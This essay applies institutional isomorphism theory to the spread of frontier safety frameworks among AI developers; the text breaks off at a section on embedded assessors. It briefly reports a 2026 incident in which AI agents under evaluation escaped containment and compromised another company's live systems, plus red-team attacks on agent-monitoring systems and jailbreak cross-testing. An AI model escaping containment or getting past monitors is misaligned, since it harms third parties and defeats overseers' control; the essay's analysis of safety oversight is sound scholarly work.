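# Institutional isomorphism and the spread of safety practices among AI developers

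## The theory of why organizations grow alike

Institutional isomorphism is sociologists' term for the way organizations in the same line of work come to resemble each other because each wants to be accepted as a proper organization of its kind. The form they come to share may or may not work better. Two American sociologists, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gave the idea its standard form in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), and they had hospitals, schools, publishers and television stations in mind. The AI industry is a more recent case. Since September 2023, a dozen companies have published policies on how they will keep their most advanced models from causing severe harm, and those policies have much the same parts.

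A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. An AI developer here is a company that trains its own advanced general-purpose models. Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. The first framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* restated the central promise, which was to pause the scaling-up of its models, or delay their release, whenever scaling exceeded the company's ability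 to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic added that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a frontier AI safety policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the South Korean firm Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each company lays out how it will evaluate its models for severe risks, secure them against theft, safeguard their release and hold itself accountable. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined them later.

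Some of the borrowing is documented. Anthropic credited its approach to a framework originated by ARC Evals, the group now called METR. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the frameworks, also includes example drafts, which METR describes as illustrative only. So developers did not all invent these policies separately. The record does not show why they borrowed, or how much of the similarity would have arisen anyway because the companies build similar models and face similar dangers.

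### Fields, and two ways of growing alike

Much of the organization theory of the early 1980s tried to explain why organizations differ. DiMaggio and Powell asked why they are so similar. They had noticed that many industries began with varied organizations, which then came under strong pressure to become alike once the industry had settled. American textbook publishing, for example, began with many kinds of publisher and ended with two dominant ones, the large bureaucratic generalist and the small specialist. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose "iron cage" gave their paper its title, had attributed the spread of bureaucracy mainly to market competition. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had since become the main cause.

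DiMaggio and Powell studied whole organizational fields. They define a field as the producers of similar goods or services together with their main suppliers, customers and regulators, provided that people recognize the whole as one area of activity. This is wider than a market. For AI developers, it would include chip makers, cloud companies, investors, outside testers and governments. In DiMaggio and Powell's view, researchers can't draw a field's boundary in advance and have to find it by looking for certain developments: organizations deal with each other more often, some come to dominate while others form alliances, each has more information to cope with, and all become aware of taking part in a common enterprise. The Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies made the same promise, look like an instance of that awareness.

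Once a field has formed, the reasons for adopting a new practice change as it spreads. Early adopters mostly want to perform better, but past a certain point, adopting the practice does more for an organization's legitimacy (its acceptance by others as a proper organization of its kind) than for its performance. DiMaggio and Powell's main evidence was a study by Lynne Zucker and Pamela Tolbert of civil service reform in American cities. In the early years, whether a city reformed was closely tied to its size, number of immigrants, social makeup and the strength of its reform movements. Later, these features no longer mattered. DiMaggio and Powell took this to mean that late-reforming cities were conforming to a settled idea of what a city government should look like. But the features could also have stopped mattering because reform had become cheap and its benefits well known, giving nearly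 every city reason to adopt it.

The article distinguishes competitive from institutional isomorphism. In competitive isomorphism, organizations grow alike because the same market and technical conditions make the same solution work best. Organizations with worse solutions fail, or their managers learn the better one. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman had built a theory on the first process, the failure of organizations with worse solutions. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that competition explains a good deal where it is free and open, and in the early stages of adoption. But organizations also compete for political influence and legitimacy, and being similar to others helps them do so. A conventional organization is easier to do business with, attracts people who are building careers, and fits the categories that officials use when they award grants and contracts. Institutional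 isomorphism is growing alike for these reasons, and it can happen without any evidence that the shared form works better. In an example DiMaggio and Powell take from Mary Fennell's work, a hospital may add a service because other hospitals in the region offer it, even if its patients have no particular need for it.

Two disclaimers in the footnotes of DiMaggio and Powell's article matter when applying it to AI safety. First, they did not try to weigh technically useful changes against other changes, because they thought organizations in one field mostly share a technology anyway. They described how organizations can become alike for reasons other than efficiency, but did not show that any particular similarity arose that way. Second, they granted that managers may be sincerely trying to improve things. Their theory is about which options managers regard as reasonable, so an executive who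 fully believes in a safety framework may still have considered only the kind that other developers had already published.

### Three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell name three sources of institutional isomorphism, which they call coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure comes from the organizations that one depends on and from the expectations of the surrounding society. It can take the form of force, persuasion or an invitation to join in. DiMaggio and Powell's plainest example is the manufacturer that installs new pollution controls because environmental law requires them. The pressure is often subtler. Neighbourhood associations committed to participatory democracy develop a hierarchy because their donors are hierarchical and want to deal with somebody in charge. Private customers can apply the same pressure as a state. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and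 Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of a firm that must hold an ISO certificate, proof that it meets an international standard, before a buyer will accept it as a supplier. DiMaggio and Powell conceded that much of what organizations do under such pressure is ceremony, but they thought it still had effects. People hired for the sake of appearances begin to argue for the importance of their own function, and over the years this can shift power inside the organization.

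Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy one another under uncertainty. An organization that understands its own technology poorly, or has unclear goals, can find a workable answer with little effort by copying a peer. The peer may not know that others are copying it, or want them to. Organizational models spread by accident when employees change jobs, and on purpose through consulting firms and trade associations. "The Iron Cage Revisited" gives the example of a large public television station that followed a consulting firm's advice and reorganized itself into separate divisions, as big corporations do. The station's managers doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some of the divisions duplicated each other's work. The managers went ahead because they believed the change would show the corporations they dealt with, as sponsors and possible partners, that the station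 had become businesslike.

Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training carry the same ideas of good practice into whichever organization employs them, and their professional networks spread new ideas between employers. Hiring and promotion strengthen the effect because employers recruit from the same schools, use the same criteria, and promote along the same paths. DiMaggio and Powell cite a study of school superintendents in Wisconsin who were so alike in background and outlook that their further advancement looked random.

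DiMaggio and Powell noted that these types are analytical and that observers cannot always tell them apart in practice. An outside body might require an organization to perform some task and also specify which profession must perform it, which would combine coercive and normative pressure. DiMaggio and Powell treat the television station as a case of copying, yet its managers also wanted to impress the corporations whose money they needed. AI developers would be just as hard to sort. A company that modelled its framework on Anthropic's after signing the Seoul commitments, with staff who had trained in the same places, would fit all three types.

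Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that most studies assume organizations in a field grow alike and examine only the pressures on them; few have checked whether they do grow alike. Those that did check got mixed results. One study they review found that American college programmes became more varied as the field matured. Another, by Rachel Ashworth and colleagues, found that British public bodies had largely complied with outside pressure but had converged on common practices much less. Jens Beckert (2010) argues that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell identified can also make organizations less alike, so finding a pressure at work does not show which effect it had. Research on AI developers therefore needs to establish how alike they are, and in what respect, separately from explaining why.

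### When the pull should be strongest

DiMaggio and Powell drew twelve hypotheses from their argument, six about individual organizations and six about whole fields, but did not test them. All twelve assume that other things are equal, and testing them requires some measure of how alike organizations are. DiMaggio and Powell suggested choosing a characteristic and checking whether its variation across the field narrows over time. Eight of the hypotheses bear on AI developers. The table below uses DiMaggio and Powell's letters and numbers, but its last column, which applies the hypotheses to the AI industry, is not from the 1983 article.

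| Condition | Predicted result | Where to look among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on another organization (A-1) | The dependent organization comes to resemble the one it depends on | Cloud suppliers, large investors |
| Centralized resources (A-2) | The fewer places an organization can turn to for what it needs, the more it comes to resemble its providers | A few chip makers and funders |
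| Uncertain link between means and ends (A-3) | The organization models itself on those it thinks successful | Safety tests of unproven protective value |
| Ambiguous goals (A-4) | The same | Promises of both rapid progress and caution |
| Shared credentials (A-5) | Organizations that hire by degree resemble others in the field | Researchers from the same university programmes |
| Trade and professional associations (A-6) | Organizations with active members resemble others in the field | Joint industry bodies |
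| Dealings with the state (B-2) | The whole field grows more alike | Summit commitments, government testing |
| Few visible models (B-3) | The field grows alike faster | The handful of frameworks that came first |

The table omits four hypotheses. Three extend the same ideas about resources, uncertainty and professions to the field as a whole. The fourth is that a field with a stable centre and a recognized order of status will be more uniform.

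Under hypothesis A-4, organizations with unclear or disputed goals imitate others because they cannot easily show results and so depend on appearing legitimate. Their members may also have buried a disagreement about the organization's purpose, and copying another organization lets them avoid reopening it. For B-3, DiMaggio and Powell expected that once enough organizations had adopted the dominant form, it would spread faster. They also thought that newcomers to an uncertain field, who might otherwise bring variety, would imitate established practice to make up for being new.

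### How a practice spreads

A separate body of research studies diffusion, the spread of a practice through a population over time. The share of the population that has adopted a practice usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. The simplest model that produces this curve assumes that people or organizations adopt the practice through contact with those who already have it. If p is the share that has adopted, that share grows at the rate k × p × (1 − p), where k measures how readily contact leads to adoption. The rate is 0.09k when a tenth of the population has the practice, peaks at 0.25k when half have it, and falls back to 0.09k at nine tenths, because few are left to adopt it. Late adopters are those who adopt on the upper part of the curve, when most others already have the practice.

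An S-shaped adoption curve can result from a common cause as well as from imitation, so a count of safety frameworks by date cannot distinguish the two. If every developer wrote its framework independently, when its own models became dangerous enough to call for one, and those moments clustered around a single year, the running total would follow the same curve. With only a dozen companies, the count can barely show a curve at all.

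Why do some practices spread faster than others? Everett Rogers, the American communication scholar whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) did most to shape this research, traced the difference to five features. What counts, as TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* explains, is how potential adopters perceive them:

- Relative advantage: whether the practice seems better than what it replaces.
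- Compatibility: whether it fits the adopter's values, experience and needs. The Open University gives the example of contraception, whose spread depends heavily on a community's religious beliefs.
- Complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use. This one slows a practice down.
- Trialability: whether adopters can experiment with it on a small scale first.
- Observability: how visible the results are to others.

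A frontier safety framework scores unevenly on Rogers's list. Its relative advantage is hard to judge, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent have not occurred, either at companies with a framework or at those without one. A company can try one out fairly easily, since it can publish a version and then revise it. METR's index shows Anthropic's policy going from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026, followed by version 3.4. A framework is only partly observable, because anyone can read the document but few outsiders can watch the testing and security work it describes. DiMaggio and Powell similarly observed that, for organizational models in general, a change of structure is easy to see from outside and a change of policy or strategy is much harder to see. Rogers's account therefore implies that the text of a framework should spread more readily than the work behind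 it.

### Paper policies and policies that miss their purpose

A policy can spread from one organization to another on paper without governing what people in those organizations do. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that organizations decouple when the form society expects of them is inefficient, or when different parts of society expect incompatible things. They adopt the expected structure, gain legitimacy and keep working as before. This works only as long as outsiders trust that the organization does what it claims to do, so an organization that decouples has reason to avoid inspection, or at least to control it. DiMaggio and Powell expected somewhat less decoupling than Meyer and Rowan did, because they thought ceremonial practices tend to bring real internal changes.

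An organization can also carry out its policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe this as a gap between means and ends. They argue that it is more common and more consequential than the familiar gap between policy and practice, which has drawn attention away from it. They expect a means-ends gap to make an organization's internal structure more complicated, keep it in constant reform, and divert money and effort from its core goals.

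Means-ends gaps are most likely in opaque fields, which Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes as fields where observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, working out what causes what, and measuring results. Wijen's example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for responsibly caught fish or responsibly logged timber. Some studies of these standards found a benefit, some a modest one, and some none or even a negative effect. Wijen also argues that keeping firms from adopting a standard only for show can widen the gap between means and ends. To prevent such adoption, designers write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives to them and circulate best practices, but these measures suit complicated and varied problems badly because they leave local people little room to use their judgement. Wijen thinks designers can soften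 this trade-off, for instance by getting firms to take a standard's goals as their own and by allowing variants for particular settings, but cannot remove it.

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Skipping the test when a release date is near would be decoupling. If the developer runs the test every time, exactly as written, but the test is too weak to detect the ability, there is a means-ends gap. An inspector with access to the company's records could catch the skipped test, but a developer using the weak test would pass inspection, as would every developer that had copied it.

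There are three competing explanations for why AI developers have similar safety practices. One is that developers copy each other to look responsible to the governments, customers, investors and employees they depend on. Another is that copying spreads practices that work, because developers learn from whoever has found a good way to test or guard a model. It may also be that copying matters little, and that developers have similar practices because similar models raise similar problems, which have a limited number of sensible solutions.

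## The view that developers copy in order to look responsible

The first explanation is that developers publish safety frameworks because governments, customers, investors and employees expect a responsible AI company to have one. This claim is only about why the practice spreads, so a company may still believe in its framework, and the framework may still help. Few people have argued this at length about the companies that train the most advanced models, so the best case for it rests largely on older sociology.

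### Why organizations keep rules that do not steer the work

Meyer and Rowan, who introduced the idea of decoupling, wanted to explain why formal organization kept spreading even though field studies repeatedly found that official rules had little effect on daily work. Staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that formal rules bring acceptance. Modern societies share beliefs about the proper way to pursue many goals, such as that a sick worker must see a doctor or that a large firm must have a personnel department. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take the approved method for granted without checking what it achieves, not that the beliefs are false.

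Safety was one of their examples. A company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Firms also pay for economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them as proof that they decided carefully. A frontier safety framework could likewise reassure outsiders now and help defend the developer after an accident.

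Meyer and Rowan thought this applied to some organizations more than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, so a car maker has to build cars that work. It is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate a particular graduate, so schools depend more on certified teachers and an approved curriculum. An AI developer resembles the car maker in its product work and the school in its safety work, because customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code but not whether the developer's precautions would stop a rare disaster. If the theory holds for AI, it should apply far more to safety work than to the product.

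Managers of an organization that depends on outside acceptance can avoid close checks on its work by handing it to professionals, stating goals loosely and collecting little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore data on how many they cure. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting. Organizations in the same industry therefore tend to look alike on paper but vary considerably in practice. If AI developers behave this way, similar safety frameworks are poor evidence that companies do similar safety work.

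The theory also covers leaders. Meyer and Rowan wrote that powerful organizations try to get their own procedures accepted as society's rules, as car makers do when they influence the legal standards for cars. Rivals then have to meet rules shaped by another company's design. Anthropic's wish that every frontier developer adopt a policy like its own fits this description, though a company that simply thought such policies reduced danger would want the same thing.

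The 1977 article offered examples and hypotheses but no data. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* (1994), the sociologists Tolbert and Zucker observed that researchers still did not know whether organizations regularly decouple their structures from their work, or how the cost of such structures compares with the resources they bring in.

### The evidence from city governments

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker had themselves supplied the best-known evidence for the theory in their 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities. Civil service rules require a city to hire and promote staff by fixed procedures instead of political favour. The reform was partly a fight over power, because its advocates often came from elite families who had lost control of local office to political machines dominated by immigrants. Large cities with many immigrants were therefore the most likely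 to have the conflict that the reform was meant to settle.

Tolbert and Zucker followed cities' adoption of civil service reform from the 1880s to the mid-1930s and tested, for each period, whether a city's characteristics predicted its decision. Zucker (1987) summarized the result in *Institutional Theories of Organization*. A city's size and the foreign-born share of its population predicted adoption from 1885 to 1914, but not from 1915 to 1934. The public argument for reform also changed, from early reports that presented civil service as a cure for corrupt party bosses to later ones that presented it as something any modern, efficient city government had to have.

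Other studies found similar patterns. According to Zucker's review, the complexity of a city's budget predicted the growth of its finance agencies from 1907 to 1932 but not from 1933 to 1975. Firm size became a much weaker predictor of which firms set up a specialized personnel department between 1935 and 1946. One study tested whether organizations in a field become more alike, using the school systems of 48 American states. It measured variation among the states with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. For the ratio of superintendents to school districts, the coefficient fell from 1.05 to 0.29 over forty years, and this convergence did not depend on central funding.

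If cities reform to solve a problem, those with the worst problem should reform first, and until 1914 they did. The change in the public argument supports DiMaggio and Powell's view that cities reforming later were conforming to a settled idea of proper government.

The weakest step in that reading is inferring a new motive from the lack of a correlation. The same numbers could also result from cheaper reform, better-known benefits, or a change in which cities had yet to reform. If most large cities with many immigrants had reformed by 1915, the remaining cities would have differed less in size and makeup, so those traits would have explained less. Zucker listed political shifts and competitive advantage as rival explanations for a change in the stated reasons. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, a later study of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, also gives local conditions a larger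 role. It analyzed how long cities took to reform and found that city size, foreign-born share, region, election rules and state law largely determined when and where reform came. The study covers years before and after 1915, so early adopters may account for part of that result. Even so, it casts some doubt on the well-known claim that local conditions stopped mattering.

Nobody could repeat the test properly on AI developers yet. It would require a measure of how much each developer needed a framework, such as how dangerous its models were when it adopted one, and more than a dozen companies, to compare early adopters with late ones. Companies that published frameworks after May 2024 may also have been keeping the promise they made at Seoul, and so responding to governments as much as to other developers.

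### Why AI safety invites copying

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to imitate each other most when their goals are unclear and they cannot tell which methods work. Both conditions are unusually strong in AI safety.

Older industries built up safety standards over decades of operation, often after accidents. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that AI developers have no such record and are writing their standards while they release their models. Without a mature standard, whatever the industry already does becomes the baseline. No developer can yet show that its practices would prevent a catastrophe, so the easiest way to defend them is to show that other developers do the same. Developers can still learn from smaller failures without imitating each other, because such failures show that a particular safeguard did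 not work. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems.

Developers also have conflicting goals, since they compete to release better models quickly while promising to be careful. Barkett and colleagues argue that this competition, together with the rivalry between the United States and China, has shifted the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. A company can adopt a common template for its framework without first deciding how much delay it would accept to avoid a given amount of risk.

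Outsiders also see little beyond the document itself, and even its passages on oversight are mostly statements of intent. METR's list of elements that the frameworks share describes accountability as "intentions to implement" internal and external checks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) is harsher, describing developers as deciding for themselves what safety means, judging whether they have met their own standard and revising their commitments alone, with no outside forum where they must justify their decisions.

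Under these conditions, a developer can satisfy its audience, and perhaps itself, by publishing the kind of document that respected developers already have. A different approach would be harder to defend. Meyer and Rowan argued that an organization that invents its own structure has no ready explanation that others accept, so critics can more easily call it negligent.

A practice also spreads faster if somebody argues for it. Tolbert and Zucker call such people champions. A champion persuades organizations that they share a problem, then presents a particular structure as the solution. METR comes close to this role, since it helped create the frameworks and publishes example drafts and lists of their common parts. It matches the description only partly, because Tolbert and Zucker mostly had in mind people with a material stake in the change, such as the personnel managers who promoted formal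 hiring procedures after the Second World War.

### How much evidence there is about AI companies

The newsletter writer Charley Johnson makes the argument about AI most directly. In *The Responsible AI Cage*, Johnson argues that organizations publish ethics frameworks, convene advisory boards and hire heads of responsible AI largely to show that they belong among those that take AI seriously. Johnson has the impression that whether these steps change the organizations' decisions is secondary, but calls this anecdotal and offers no data. The essay's main example is philanthropic grants that require government reformers to use AI, which is far from the safety practices of companies that build models. Johnson also describes the similarity that DiMaggio and Powell noticed among organizations as having nothing to do with efficiency, whereas they accepted that competition explains part of it.

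For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees mostly found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help, but the way the companies ran made their work difficult. Companies prioritized product launches, so a recommendation that would delay one was unlikely to be adopted. They rewarded staff for measurable results, which ethics work seldom produced, and frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns anyway took a personal risk. Ali and colleagues concluded that the companies had decoupled policy, practice and outcome.

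Their study is limited evidence for the copying view. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the 25 who spoke may not be typical. The interviews concerned fairness, privacy and similar issues, and the paper appeared a few months before the first frontier safety framework. Above all, the interviews show what happened to ethics policies after companies adopted them, not why companies adopted them.

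Other works extend the theory to related subjects. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to AI start-ups, which can win acceptance from funders and regulators by complying with some of their field's norms while keeping the practices that serve them in the market. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), on how financial organizations manage the risks of AI, contrasts it with contingency theory, which holds that organizations should have different arrangements because their circumstances differ. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes beyond decoupling by hypothesizing that as companies add layers of legal, ethical, audit and compliance review, authority becomes so dispersed that their control over AI systems weakens.

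Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy that frontier AI developers have the same organizational habits as NASA before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing while it was developing the 737 MAX. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say that the cases do not establish how often such habits end in failure.

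Existing work gives some reason to think that ethics and safety policies at AI companies can diverge from what the companies do, but it offers almost no direct evidence that one frontier developer adopted a practice to be accepted as another's equal.

### Three predictions

One can test the view by asking which parts of a safety practice a company would copy if acceptance were its main reward. Suppose a developer adopts a part of a practice when s + v × a > c, an inequality none of these authors uses. Here s is the safety benefit the developer expects, a is the value it places on acceptance, v is the share of that part outsiders can see, from 0 to 1, and c is the cost. On the copying view, developers know so little about s that it hardly affects their choice, so v × a has to exceed c by itself.

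The first prediction is that the visible, easy parts of a practice will spread before the hidden, demanding ones. Say acceptance is worth 10 units of effort to a developer. Publishing a list of capability thresholds, which everyone can see, might take 2, so developers publish. Guarding a model against theft by a hostile state might take 8, and if outsiders can see only a fifth of that work, it earns 2 in acceptance, so developers put it off. The evidence so far is compatible with this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many frameworks describe similar approaches to managing risk but differ in how often they require tests and in how much they commit the developer to do afterwards. Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect joint preparation in case prevention fails. Mengesha attributes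 this to each company bearing the cost of such preparation while everyone would benefit.

That explanation involves no copying, and it exposes a weakness in the prediction, since any company that watches its budget will do the cheap things first. To tell copying apart from thrift, a researcher would have to compare cheap practices that outsiders cannot see with expensive ones that they can. Rehearsing the decision to halt a model's release is cheap, and nobody outside would see it. Paying an independent organization to test a model and publish the results is expensive and very visible. If developers skip the rehearsal and pay for the outside test, they are probably responding to outside observers.

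The second prediction is that late adopters will have thinner versions of the practice. If early adopters resemble the early reforming cities, they have a problem to solve and build something that addresses it. Late adopters mainly want the benefits of having the practice, so they should do the least that still counts, such as naming a danger without saying what level of ability would trigger a response. Outside reviewers' scores of the frameworks offer one way to check this.

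A fair comparison of early and late adopters has to allow for how capable each company's models are, because a late adopter may have weaker models and so need less protection. Tolbert and Zucker also expected a structure to vary less between organizations as its champions explain it more fully. In that case, late versions might be similar to one another and still have substance, particularly if a good template were free.

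The third prediction is that a practice will persist without evidence that it works. Its acceptance does not depend on results, so a company has no reason to stop when results are missing. Meyer and Rowan noted that people and governments go on funding schools and hospitals almost automatically, whatever is known about how well they teach or cure. But Tolbert and Zucker thought a lack of demonstrable results could slowly end a practice, especially once promoters offered a newer one for the same purpose. The prediction should therefore be that a framework lasts until the field accepts a replacement.

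Keeping a safety practice is weak evidence of a developer's motives. A sincere developer would keep a precaution against a catastrophe that has not happened, just as people keep smoke alarms in houses that have never burned. How developers respond when a practice turns out to fail would be better evidence. If researchers show that a widely used test misses a dangerous ability, a developer that uses the test for safety has a reason to replace it at once, while one that uses it to gain acceptance can wait until others replace theirs. Chemical companies, hospitals and nuclear plants have copied safety practices for long enough to leave a record on such questions, but AI developers have not.

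### Whether a company can seek both

One objection to this view is that developers can want both to look responsible and to be responsible, and that the first desire may well lead to the second. Meyer and Rowan would have agreed with much of this. They wrote that the good faith behind ceremonial rules is "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to an organization's public image also work behind the scenes to make things run. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse overall.

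Civil service reform supports the objection. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, a study of the same wave of municipal reform, found that cities that adopted civil service went on to spend a larger share of their budgets on roads and sewers, which take a long time to produce benefits. The study controlled for differences between cities and between years. Its hypothesis was that professional officials are willing to wait longer for results than political appointees are. Even if many cities reformed to keep up appearances, as Tolbert and Zucker argued, the reform could still have changed what those cities did. However, the average effect may hide a difference between early and late adopters, and the late adopters are the ones that matter here.

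Practices copied for appearance can also change an organization's main work. DiMaggio and Powell studied 111 art museums and found that those under stronger pressure to conform divided their staff and budgets between administration and art in more similar ways. They concluded that organizations cannot easily keep every such change separate from their core activity. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff at technology companies who were trying to bring practice back into line with the published principles, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) likewise stresses how much discretion individual employees can have to reshape their companies. Such employees could hold their managers to a framework that the developer published for show.

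Tolbert and Zucker raised a further difficulty for the view that the practices are merely for show. They called it an "unanswered riddle" why a structure would impress anyone if everybody knows that it has no effect on what people do. They added that new structures take money and effort, so managers who create one usually believe that it has some value.

These points are strong objections to the claim that copied safety practices are empty. They are much weaker objections to the claim that the search for acceptance influences which practices spread, because that can happen even when developers are sincere. Barkett and colleagues stress that the managers and engineers who approved the Challenger launch were competent and believed that it was safe. The audience's ability to judge safety practices matters more than developers' sincerity. If governments and customers can tell a strong test from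 a weak one, a developer that wants their approval has to run the strong one. If they can't, the weak test earns the same approval at a lower cost, and a developer that prefers the strong one has to pay the difference itself.

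## The view that copying spreads practices that work

When the audience can judge safety work, copying should raise standards, because developers then have to match what the best of them have shown is possible. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and the idea was one reason for founding the company.

### Anthropic's argument

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes three ways one careful company could make the others safer. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to match those practices. Its detailed analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei distinguishes this approach from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe kind.

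Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

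Companies are still seeking acceptance here, as in the first explanation, but from the researchers they want to hire. An experienced machine-learning researcher can judge a safety test better than most legislators or customers can, so a rival that offers a hollow version may fail to hire that researcher. However, the only evidence is the recollection of Amodei, who has a stake in the matter. He names no practice or rival, and a company can become much more interested in a practice without adopting it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

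When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its 2023 policy in February 2026, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The dates fit this claim, since OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But timing is nearly all the evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced them, and it fits other causes too. ARC Evals had promoted the idea behind the policy to the whole industry. OpenAI and Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for serious dangers before release, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. I think an account from inside either company of why it wrote its framework when it did would be much better evidence than the dates.

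The race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, but Amodei also concedes that a careful company in the lead speeds up the whole field. So even if Anthropic did cause its rivals to adopt frameworks, the benefit would have to outweigh any harm from the faster pace.

### Whether ceremony turns into real work

The argument that copying spreads practices that work does not depend on developers starting with good motives. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations could keep what they do for show separate from their actual work for a long time. DiMaggio and Powell disagreed, citing Ritti and Goldner's argument that staff come to advocate for their own functions and gradually gain power.

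An AI developer might publish a framework to satisfy a government and commit to writing a test report before each major release. The person assigned to write the report would need computing time, early access to the model and a place in the release schedule, and would soon ask for a colleague. After several releases, engineers would expect a report, and a manager would have to defend leaving it out.

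Meyer and Rowan would probably answer that managers can let the safety team write its reports and still release the model on the planned date. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had experienced something similar. So which side is right depends on whether the safety team controls anything its managers need. It does if the company must have the team's signature before release, or if an outsider can publish the team's findings.

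### Copying the common, the successful and the effective

Imitation spreads what works only if organizations choose what to copy by its results. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, tested whether organizations do this by studying how firms choose an investment bank to advise them on buying another company, and distinguished three kinds of imitation. In frequency imitation, a firm picks the bank that many others have used. In trait imitation, it picks the bank used by firms of a certain kind, such as large or successful ones. In outcome imitation, it picks the bank whose earlier clients seem to have done well out of their deals.

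All three kinds of imitation occurred independently of one another, but outcome imitation occurred only where the outcomes were highly salient. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation and had mixed effects on the other two. This is a problem for the race to the top, because AI safety is very uncertain and frequency imitation depends least on whether a practice works.

Developers also have almost no way to judge by results which practices to copy when the outcome they want to avoid has never occurred. Suppose each developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a certain practice halves it. Over three years, twelve such developers would have about a 70 percent chance of no catastrophe if none of them used the practice and about an 83 percent chance if all of them did. A clean record is likely either way, so it is very weak evidence that the practice works.

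Developers can learn from smaller outcomes, though. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to compare notes because no single team can explore every useful way of designing such tests. A developer that copies a test because it found a problem at a rival is copying by outcome, on a small scale.

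The July 2026 Hugging Face incident was a larger, highly visible outcome. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, drew a lesson from it for the whole industry. Outside testers had usually examined a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development, and that testers needed the same access as employees. This is a limited form of outcome learning, because the incident showed that the old practice fell short but not whether the new one would do better.

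### The embedded assessors of 2026

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a developer and examine its models and safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI announced them a month apart in the autumn of 2026, which makes them a good case for studying what one developer adopts from another.

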